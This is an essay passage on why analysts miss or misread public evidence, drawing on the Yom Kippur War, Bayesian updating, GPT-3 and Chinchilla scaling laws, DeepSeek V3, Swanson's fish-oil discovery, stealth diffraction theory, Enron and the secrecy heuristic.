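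If they are right, the experiment is mainly about vision. Someone with a stack of reports can reread the first one, but Bruner and Potter's viewers could not go back. Heuer was fairly open about this gap. He applied the result to analysts only "if" it can be generalised, and in the preface to the CIA book he expected psychologists to complain of oversimplification. History provides better evidence that analysts behave this way.

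### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), placed most of the blame for the surprise on the head of military intelligence, Eli Ze'ira, and the head of its research department, Arye Shalev. It found that they had held stubbornly to a set of beliefs known as "the conception", which consisted of two assumptions:

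- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, above all by hitting its main airfields.
- Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

The second assumption was that Syria's behaviour depended on Egypt's, so in practice the whole assessment depended on whether Egypt had the aircraft or missiles it was waiting for. Egypt did not have them, and the analysts concluded that war was unlikely.

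This belief was reasonable at first. It rested on reliable information about Egyptian thinking, and events seemed to confirm it several times. But during 1972 President Sadat settled on a smaller war. Egypt would take a limited part of Sinai under the protection of better air defences, then use the crisis to force negotiations over the rest. That plan did not need long-range bombers, but Israeli intelligence did not notice the change and went on checking for them.

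By early October 1973, Israel had several signs that Egypt and Syria might attack. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the Israeli prime minister in person weeks earlier. Egyptian soldiers had permission to eat during the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, Israel intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. The armies on both fronts were larger than ever before and positioned as if to attack. Israel's analysts decided that the Syrian deployment was defensive and that the Egyptian one was an exercise like those of earlier years.

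The Agranat Commission found that confidence in this view began to weaken only on Friday 5 October, and that even then the written assessment rated war "low probability" or "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, after new intelligence arrived, Ze'ira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., so the army had nine and a half hours to prepare.

The belief also affected what evidence Israel looked for. The inquiry found that Ze'ira had other ways of gathering information that might have settled the matter, but did not use them.

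Shalev told the inquiry that he had been flexible and was willing to re-examine the conception from time to time. The commissioners checked this against his department's documents and found that his assessments never departed from the conception. People are poor judges of their own open-mindedness, and their dated written judgments are better evidence of it.

Historians disagree about how far to blame individuals. Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the war, attributes most surprise attacks to one or two people who decided that the enemy would not attack and held to that view after it stopped being true. *Sudden attack* (2022), from the Israeli security institute INSS, objects that this oversimplifies the story into one person who was right all along and another who misled everybody. The inquiry's findings give this objection some support. Ze'ira had been in the post for only a year and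 had inherited the conception from others, and no other body in Israel produced intelligence assessments that might have contradicted his. INSS (2025), written after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 surprised Israel again, describes the same pattern in Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and China's attack in Korea. In each case the defenders misread reliable warnings until the attack was under way.

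American intelligence also reviewed how it had performed before the 1973 war. The review, which Heuer quotes, describes analysts "hastily comparing" each day's material with the previous day's and producing reports "in 'assembly line fashion'". They did not consider the accumulated evidence as a whole.

### Ten weak documents

Comparing each document only with the last one can cost far more than it seems to, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some laboratory has found a much cheaper way to train AI models. Ten documents then appear over a year, such as a price cut, a job advertisement and a paper on using chips more efficiently. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2 and, if the documents are independent, doubles the odds:

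| Documents counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Now suppose a reader sees that the first document raises the chance from 1 to 2 per cent, decides that this is too little to bother with, and goes back to believing 1 per cent. If the reader treats the other nine documents the same way, they end the year at 1 per cent, though each decision seemed sensible at the time. It is often right to do nothing about a 2 per cent chance, but it is a mistake to start again from 1 per cent when the next document arrives.

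Writing about foreign policy, Jervis similarly argued that people fit contradictory information into an existing image more easily when the information arrives bit by bit, according to archived Wikisum notes on his 1968 article "Hypotheses on Misperception."

The 91 per cent figure assumes that the ten documents are independent. If they all repeat one source, the belief should rise only to about 2 per cent. If they come from five separate sources, it should rise to 24 per cent. A careful reader therefore has to trace each report to its source before combining the evidence.

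The result is also sensitive to the likelihood ratio. Ten documents raise the belief to 37 per cent if each has a ratio of 1.5, but to only 6 per cent if each has a ratio of 1.2. Hardly anyone can tell a ratio of 1.2 from one of 2 by reading a job advertisement, so two honest people could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. If the reader had also seen four documents that were half as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false, these would cancel four of the ten and leave the belief at 39 per cent. Someone who collects only the supporting documents will reach 91 per cent whether or not the hypothesis is true.

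### When it is reasonable to explain evidence away

Jervis, whom Heuer quotes on mindsets, did not think that fitting new information to an old belief is always an error. He calls it rational "under many circumstances" to decide whether to believe a message by what one thinks of its source, in a sentence from his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes for an American military school. American officials judged the Peruvian minister's rumour about Pearl Harbor by its source.

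In a 1968 article, Jervis described two opposite errors, keeping a view despite contrary evidence and giving it up too readily. He thought scholars and officials were more prone to the first. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* defends relying on expectations that an analyst has built up through long work, because they are usually right.

Bayes' rule supports this defence, but only up to a point. Suppose a reader has good reason to be 99.9 per cent sure of something, and then sees a contrary report that is 20 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. That is strong evidence, but it raises the chance that the belief is false only from 0.1 to about 2 per cent, so the reader should conclude that the report is probably mistaken or has an innocent explanation. A second independent report of the same strength raises the chance to about 29 per cent. A third raises it to 89 per cent, and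 explaining that report away too would be stubborn.

Someone who holds a belief reasonably becomes a little less sure each time they explain away evidence against it, while a stubborn person is just as sure after ten explanations. Others can't tell the two apart unless people write their probabilities down.

A belief also becomes less probable with each separate explanation it needs. If it needs five unrelated explanations, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3 per cent. Israeli analysts could explain many reports of troops, vehicles and ammunition near the Suez Canal with one assumption, that Egypt was holding a big exercise. That assumption could not explain the report that Soviet families were leaving Syria. Ze'ira later testified that this report troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it.

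Another error is to count the same belief twice. An analyst who reads troop movements as an exercise because war seems unlikely cannot then treat "another exercise" as fresh evidence that war is unlikely, because that interpretation came from the belief itself. Israeli analysts would have been justified in growing more confident after an exercise passed without war only if they had some independent reason to think Egypt had been free to attack at the time.

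Jervis's defence applies only to beliefs that are still well supported, and by October 1973 the conception no longer was. An analyst could have asked what Egypt might do with the weapons it already had. Heuer later devised a method, analysis of competing hypotheses, to make people ask such questions.

### GPT-3

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. The new model could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, but it scored only moderately better than before on many standard tests. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of building so large a model for such gains. According to Gwern, the consensus matched the title of a post from the time, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

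Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew the opposite conclusion in the 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis". On this view, larger networks with more data and computing power would keep improving and gain new abilities without any basic change of design. If so, the paper's most important result was that improvement had not levelled off even at 100 times the size.

Both sides saw the same moderate rise in test scores, which was likely whether scaling was close to its limit or far from it, so the scores alone gave little reason to favour either view. The shape of the trend was better evidence, because gains should have been shrinking if the limit was close. People who expected progress to come from clever new designs had little reason to look at the trend. They saw an old design made larger at great expense, which fitted what they already thought of OpenAI's approach.

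Within about six months opinion had turned. People had tried the model for themselves, the paper had won a best-paper award, and according to Gwern researchers were hurrying to explain that they had predicted it all along. But by then those who changed their minds also had the model's own writing to judge from. In May the paper alone probably justified giving the scaling view much more weight without treating it as settled. A researcher whose view did not change at all missed something, and may have spent another half-year on methods that larger models were about to make pointless. Gwern admits to having been interested in one such method, automated search for better network designs, and later called that work a waste of computing power compared with scaling up.

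This history comes mainly from one person who was on the winning side and wrote it two years later. One correct call is also weak evidence of good judgment, because anyone who had always been enthusiastic about scaling would have made it. Gwern's 2022 article is more informative because it lists many predictions for the next two years, with notes on how they turned out. Gwern expected video generation to be the next field that large models would take over and, citing DeepMind's Chinchilla results, expected the largest models to stop growing in parameter count. But Gwern also predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out later that year, the companies rushed to compete with it, and Gwern now calls that prediction the most important of the wrong ones.

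The entry on China reads "overrated probably". Gwern found the samples from Chinese models underwhelming and thought that Xi Jinping was damaging the country's technology industry, but also worried that Chinese research was disappearing from public view.

### DeepSeek V3 and the forecasts about China

In late December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, along with a technical report that put the cost of training it at about $5.5 million, far less than American companies were spending on comparable models. About a month later, on 27 January 2025, investors alarmed by this already public figure sold shares in AI and chip companies so heavily that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

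Some people read the report correctly within days. In his newsletter post *DeepSeek v3*, whose latest dated item is from 29 December, Zvi Mowshowitz checked the cost first. DeepSeek had assumed a price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip, which implies about 2.75 million chip-hours. Mowshowitz thought $2 was if anything too high, and accepted the total as fair as long as readers understood that it covered only computing. It did not include the cost of building the company or of the research that led to the model.

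Zvi then explained how DeepSeek had done it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, and its engineers had designed the software closely around their hardware. Zvi wrote that V3 exceeded expectations, that people should plan on DeepSeek continuing to do well, and that small models could do more than most had thought. But V3 did worse on several private tests than on the published ones, so he ranked it near OpenAI's GPT-4o but below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and thought the television channel CNBC had been too impressed. He replied "Not so fast" to those who already wanted to conclude that the United States could only race ahead.

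The stock market's later reaction is a poor measure of what readers should have concluded in December. By 27 January DeepSeek had also released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, so investors were reacting to more than a cost estimate. They may also have overreacted, since cheaper training can lead companies to train more models and buy more chips. V3 did clearly show that a Chinese company with restricted access to chips could come close to the best American models, and anyone whose strategy relied on the opposite assumption needed to revise it by New Year.

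In 2025, LessWrong users argued over whether safety researchers had fitted new evidence to old beliefs. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, the post that started the argument, collected forecasts by well-known members of the community and accused them of consistently underrating China's technical ability and its interest in AI. The author argued that being wrong was forgivable, but that these people had been confidently wrong in one direction and had published no post-mortems. The author also thought that many had campaigned for a pause in AI development on the assumption that only Western laboratories mattered.

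Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". When the remark was later held against him, he replied that the recording was two years old and that only American companies had been driving the race at the time. He compared the criticism to blaming someone for having said in 2006 that there was no recession, just because one had begun by 2008. He added that the situation had become worse and that his recent interviews reflected this. The comparison works if he was describing conditions when he spoke, but less well if people used the remark to decide whether slowing American companies would be enough, which depends on what other countries will do over the following years.

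A writer posting as garrison objected that the accusation relied on a truncated quotation. The original passage said only that a 793-page report to the US Congress gave no evidence for one commissioner's claim that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, and added that this did not prove China wasn't racing. In garrison's view, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had not pushed the limits of what AI could do, and one company's success did not show that the Chinese state was racing. But garrison conceded that part of an earlier comment by Gwern had not held up well, and that DeepSeek had made the Chinese leadership more interested in AGI.

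Much of the quarrel came from treating several beliefs as one. V3 was strong evidence against the belief that Chinese companies were too far behind to matter. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing is racing towards AGI, because a company might have built V3 either way, and it is almost no evidence about whether China would accept a treaty to slow down. The author counted V3 against all three. Some defenders answered the criticism about companies by pointing out that the Chinese government still valued stability and that China still lacked chips. Both points may be true, but neither justifies the forecast about what Chinese companies could build.

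When the author asked what evidence would change the assessment, garrison said it would take something dramatic, such as the Chinese government gathering much of the country's computing power into projects it owned or had contracted. The author replied that this made too much depend on the word "racing", since Chinese companies had caught up without any such project. Other people can check whether garrison's criterion has been met, but it is so demanding that China could overtake the United States without meeting it.

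A few people in the thread did change their minds. One had assumed that DeepSeek was merely copying the outputs of OpenAI's models but, after some discussion, agreed that China had many strong researchers. Others doubted that anyone could have done much better. One commenter wrote that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so the best available forecast would have been that some unknown Chinese laboratory would soon do something impressive. The same commenter noted that people could have spoken up in the weeks between V3 and R1, but suspected that opponents of an international AI race were reluctant to publicise news that might speed it up. If so, they had read V3 correctly and kept quiet, and forum readers could not have distinguished them from people who had missed it.

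## Known facts that nobody combines

The people who argued about DeepSeek's V3 had all read the same report, but some conclusions require combining two documents. If different people read each document, they can all understand what they read and still miss the conclusion. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge." Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone with access to a library could work out that A may affect C, but the connection stays unknown if nobody reads both groups.

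### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's own example, in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), concerns a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. The argument has four steps:

1. About 1,000 articles dealt with fish oil in the diet. Some reported that it makes blood flow more easily, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less prone to tighten.
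2. About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's syndrome. Some reported that patients tend to have thicker blood, platelets that clump more and vessels that tighten too readily.
3. The two sets of authors took no notice of each other's work, and nobody had proposed a connection.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

Swanson did not need a laboratory for this. Three shared factors make the argument stronger than a single factor would, but probably not three times as strong, because one change in the body's fats could cause all three.

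Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial in 32 patients. They concluded in April 1988 that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the sudden tightening of blood vessels. Swanson quoted this in a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, as support for the general idea. The trial is decent support for the fish oil hypothesis, although it was small and its conclusion cautious. It supports the method much less, because many substances affect the blood and most presumably do nothing for cold fingers. To judge the method, we would need to know how many such chains fail when doctors test them.

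Computer scientists have since tried to automate the search. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues extracted simple statements from medical papers, such as "X inhibits Y", linked them into a network and recovered Swanson's connection semi-automatically (*A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, 2013). This was easier than finding a new connection, because they already knew what they were looking for.

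Systems built on language models now propose connections that nobody has given them. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported that its system Robin had suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for the dry form of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin used published findings that certain cells at the back of the eye fail to clear away debris, and searched for drugs that might help them. Human researchers ran the experiments and found that ripasudil helped cultured cells clear debris. That is a weaker test than the Albany trial, so the result was promising but did not establish ripasudil as a treatment for the disease.

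### Soviet diffraction theory and stealth aircraft

Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, studied how radio waves scatter from metal objects with sharp edges. A radar wave induces currents on a metal surface, and those currents produce the echo. The usual approximation, physical optics, treats each lit patch as part of an infinite flat plate and assumes that no current flows on the shaded side. This works well in the middle of a panel but poorly near an edge, where extra currents arise.

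Ufimtsev found a way to include the echo from these extra currents. Physicists already had an exact solution for an infinitely long wedge, so he treated each edge of an object as the edge of such a wedge, calculated what the flat-plate approximation had left out, and added up the results. Where necessary, he also included waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again. In some cases the extra currents produced most of the scattered wave.

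That makes the theory useful for hiding aircraft from radar. A designer can tilt flat panels so that their mirror-like reflections miss the radar, but much of the remaining echo then comes from the edges, where physical optics is least reliable.

Ufimtsev's work on diffraction was in print for years before American aircraft designers used it. His papers began to appear in 1957. Ufimtsev (2018) dates the name "physical theory of diffraction" to a 1962 talk in Gorky and to his book of that year, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962). The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division produced an English translation under a 1971 contract and approved it for unlimited public release. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the translation with making the theory widely known in the West, and describes the theory as central to the design methods of the Skunk Works,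 Lockheed's secret projects division. Lockheed's first stealth demonstrator flew in 1977, 15 years after the book and six after the translation.

Ben Rich, who oversaw Lockheed's F-117 stealth fighter, called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". By Rich's account, Lockheed radar specialist Denys Overholser came across the translation in the mid-1970s, while working on a computer program to predict the radar echo of an aircraft made of flat panels. The book deals with strips, disks, cylinders and cones. A Soviet reader could learn from its foreword that some results were of interest for radar, but still had to think of applying them to aircraft.

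Rich's phrase probably overstates how much depended on one book. The foreword discusses a rival theory by the American mathematician Joseph Keller that also handled edges but failed in some regions, such as the boundary between light and shadow. American engineers might have reached a good enough method without Ufimtsev, perhaps later. The case shows that people with a strong reason to want a published theory can still go years without using it. Here, even the translation went unused until someone with the right problem picked it up.

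### Puzzles, mysteries and Enron

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle has an answer, and people fail to solve it because a piece is missing. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, so the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other ways to collect the missing facts. A mystery has no definite answer because the outcome depends on how many factors will interact, and people trying to understand one often have too much information. Malcolm Gladwell, quoted on the blog Isegoria, gives Osama bin Laden's whereabouts as an example of a puzzle and what would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein as an example of a mystery.

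Treverton applies the distinction between puzzles and mysteries to Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors treated the case as a puzzle in which the company had hidden the truth about its finances. But about a year before the scandal, several financial analysts had worked through Enron's long public statements and realised that the company was taking in almost no cash and had not yet received the profits it boasted of, which depended on future events. They put this to Enron, which flew its accounting team to Dallas to meet them. Treverton, following Gladwell, thinks these analysts faced a mystery, because their difficulty was too much information. A summary of one set of Enron's deals would have filled more than 100,000 pages.

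The label "mystery" fits some questions about Enron better than others. In 2000 it was a true mystery whether the company's long-term deals would make money, because that depended on energy prices and customers years ahead. It was a puzzle whether executives were committing fraud, and outsiders could hardly have solved it without evidence that investigators later used legal force to obtain. But patient readers could and did learn from that year's public financial statements whether the reported profits had arrived as cash.

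That last question fits neither of Treverton's categories, since it had an answer and no information was missing. Swanson's question was similar, because fish oil either helps or it does not, and enough had been published to make the idea worth testing. Many overlooked implications of AI papers are probably of this kind too. Someone who treats such a question as a puzzle will wait for a leak from inside the laboratory, and someone who treats it as a mystery may settle for an opinion. Both would learn more by spending an afternoon reading two documents together.

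The answer about cash gave investors enough reason to sell the shares, or at least to ask harder questions. By the definition used here, an investor who read the statements missed something if they took the reported profits for money already earned, but not if they only failed to suspect a crime.

### The Chinchilla calculation

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how far, on average, it was from giving full probability to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

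In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Encouraged by this advice and by the success of GPT-3, laboratories built larger and larger models but hardly increased the amount of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

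In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that developers should increase model size and training data at about the same rate. They attributed the older advice partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0.

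They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The printed constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

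That July a blogger known as nostalgebraist put existing models into the formula, in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. For Gopher, 280 billion to the power 0.34 is about 7,799, and 406.4 ÷ 7,799 gives 0.052. Likewise 300 billion to the power 0.28 is about 1,635, and 410.7 ÷ 1,635 gives 0.251. The full calculation looks like this, with rounding only at the end:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
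|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Making Gopher infinitely large would have lowered its loss by only 0.052, while unlimited data would have lowered it by 0.251, nearly five times as much. The same formula implies that the race to build larger models had achieved little. Megatron-Turing NLG was three times the size of GPT-3, but its predicted loss is only about 0.012 lower.

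Nostalgebraist concluded that data, more than size, was holding models back. Hoffmann and colleagues had partly made this point in their paper by calling for more attention to datasets. But they printed the constants in an appendix, some twenty pages after the table of existing models, and did not do the calculation for each model. The calculation showed how much more the models were limited by data than by size, and it raised the question of how much good text exists, which belongs to a different field. Anyone planning a trillion-parameter model in the spring of 2022 had reason to do the same arithmetic, which takes a few minutes.

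The post also claimed that no model trained on Gopher's data could match Chinchilla, however large it was. With the printed constants, this is correct. An infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. But the margin is under 0.005, so a small error in the constants could reverse the result.

### The fault in the formula

The constants in the Chinchilla paper's formula turned out to be wrong. In April 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published a replication called *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, where each dot stood for one training run and its colour showed the loss. They read the dots' positions and colours from the image file, collected 245 runs, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula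 again.

They found two errors. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged its errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That looks harmless, but β is an exponent applied to numbers in the hundreds of billions, and for a typical dataset the rounding inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. Putting Gopher and Chinchilla through all three sets of constants gives:

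| Predicted loss | Constants as printed | DeepMind's constants before rounding | Fit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.993 | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model, Gopher's data | 1.941 | 1.914 | 1.949 |

The claim about size fails in both right-hand columns, and undoing the rounding alone overturns it. On the new fit, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla using only Gopher's data. But training it would take nearly seven times as much computing power as training Chinchilla, so building it would still be a poor choice.

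The main conclusion still holds, but less strongly. In the new fit, limited data adds 0.132 to Gopher's loss and limited size adds 0.050, so data was still the larger problem, by a factor of 2.6 instead of nearly 5. For Chinchilla, the two are nearly equal, at 0.075 for data and 0.081 for size. Data was the main constraint on the models laboratories built before Chinchilla, but according to the corrected formula, it isn't for a model built on Chinchilla's plan.

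The rule of thumb people took from the paper, about 20 training tokens per parameter, did not depend on the faulty fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods, and the new fit agrees with those results.

Readers could have found the problem with Chinchilla's printed constants in 2022. If a developer splits a fixed budget optimally between model size and data, increasing either by the same small percentage should reduce the loss by the same amount. In the formula, that amount is proportional to the size or data term multiplied by its exponent. For Chinchilla, the printed constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, while the corrected constants give 0.028 for both. The printed constants therefore imply that DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more data, at about 70 tokens per parameter, yet the paper's other methods gave about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues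 had noticed that the formula-based method favoured smaller models, but they attributed this to a curve in the data.

Another clue was the paper's range of uncertainty for one exponent, which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The more exact constants were also public, in comments in the paper's source files. Meanwhile, other researchers went on using the printed values. Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's post, estimates of carbon emissions, plans for small models and several of Epoch's own studies among the affected work.

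### Later work on scaling

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem, which turned out not to matter much. The Chinchilla paper's parameter counts did not match its descriptions of the models, and differed by up to 15.2 per cent from what a standard formula gives. When they repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, they got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. They then distorted the counts on purpose, and found that multiplying them all by a constant changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it steady across budgets, whereas adding a constant made it drift as budgets grew.

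A better formula may replace Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's older law linked model size and data. In one comparison, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models, and less than half when predicting longer training. But the two formulas' errors were nearly equal for the runs furthest from those used in the fit, and any conclusion about an infinitely large model requires extrapolating even further.

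The rule of 20 gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. That is narrower than people sometimes assume, because it leaves out the cost of running the model. A company that expects millions of users has to pay that cost too, and will often do better with a smaller model that it trains for longer.

A formula that predicted loss perfectly would still miss much of the improvement in AI models since 2022. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index of general ability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Jared Kaplan, now chief science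 officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, ability at a fixed pretraining loss still rises about half as fast (35 to 75 per cent) as the best of these models improve overall. The formula applies only to pretraining, so it did not justify concluding in 2022 that progress would stall when the text ran out.

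Public discussion of pretraining loss resumed in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) released figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published an analysis for the research group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

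This could mean that AI had begun to speed up research on AI. LessWrong user gw suggested a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), based on other public facts. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If so, much of the sudden fall was delayed progress arriving together, and there is no reason to expect the new rate to last. Gw did not claim to have proved this, but called it the explanation to beat. The evidence for OpenAI's earlier difficulties is mostly outside reporting, so it deserves less weight than the loss figures.

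In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated a public index of AI ability by company. Progress seemed to speed up across the industry in 2024, but the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. Many people attributed that later change to AI agents helping with research. Nostalgebraist asked why it shouldn't instead be the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already had, reaching Anthropic a year later, but conceded that the data are sparse and noisy.

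### What the successful combiners had

Searching for useful combinations of facts is impractical without a specific question. Ten thousand papers can form about 50 million pairs, and checking each pair for one minute would take 95 years of continuous work. Overholser needed to know how strong a radar echo a particular shape would return, and the Enron analysts wanted to know where the cash was. With a question like that, a person can discard nearly all the pairs and recognise the missing fact when they find it. The Air Force's translators had Ufimtsev's whole book but no such question, because they were not designing an aircraft.

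The people who combined the facts also knew enough about two subjects to see the connection. Overholser could follow difficult mathematics and understood radar and aircraft shapes. Swanson, who was not a doctor, had to learn enough from both sets of medical papers to see what they shared. Two people who each know one subject can make the connection if they talk. This is one reason it matters that specialists in public records and people working on AI safety rarely work together, as Bollinger and colleagues found.

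Somebody also has to do the work of combining the facts. Nostalgebraist's arithmetic took little time, but deciding that it was worth doing took a careful reading of an appendix. Recovering 245 training runs from the colours of a chart took much longer, and few readers would do it out of curiosity. Epoch's researchers had a stronger reason, because they had used the formula in their own forecasts and an error in it could make those forecasts wrong.

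These are only the cases that worked, so we can't tell from them how often a question, the right knowledge and enough time lead to a discovery. People who had all three and found nothing rarely write about it. Others combine public facts and reach a false conclusion, and their argument can look just as convincing even though one step is wrong. For example, Nostalgebraist's claim about infinitely large models used correct arithmetic and a good source, but it depended on the third decimal place of an exponent.

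## Correct readings that are not passed on or acted on

A person can read the right documents and combine them correctly, but nothing changes unless the conclusion reaches someone who can act on it and that person believes it. Both steps failed repeatedly in Israel before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Psychologists have studied some of the more general reasons in experiments.

### Secret information looks better

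American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to public sources, which sometimes makes their analysis less accurate, according to the National Intelligence University (2023). They may prefer it because secret reports are better, or because people think more highly of any report marked "secret".

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested the second explanation in three experiments about American foreign policy. In the first, people made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, people judged documents that seemed to come from the State Department and the National Security Council. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the information 7.46 on average when it was secret and 6.93 when it was public, according to Richey (2013) in *Do Intel Analysts Believe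 Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*. Richey also reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of the information's quality and the decision's quality, so a secrecy label may make a policy look wiser too.

A half-point difference on such a scale is small and not obviously a mistake. In The New York Times, the researchers argued that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret. Richards Heuer, commenting under Richey's post, asked what evidence there was that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's account of the same event. One of Richey's colleagues replied that people in the experiments had the same information under both labels. Outside an experiment, readers can learn something from the label if officials use it with care, but very little if officials stamp "secret" on nearly everything.

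Underweighting each public document even slightly can add up to a large error over many documents. If five independent public documents each have a likelihood ratio of 4, together they raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent. Someone who gives each document a ratio of only 3, because anyone could have read it, reaches about 20 per cent.

A system card resembles the public documents in the experiments, although the experiments did not involve AI. So a worrying sentence on page 90 of a card would probably get more attention if it appeared in a leaked memo.

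### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

A document that thousands of people can open may get less checking than one sent to a single person. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, where they heard another student apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

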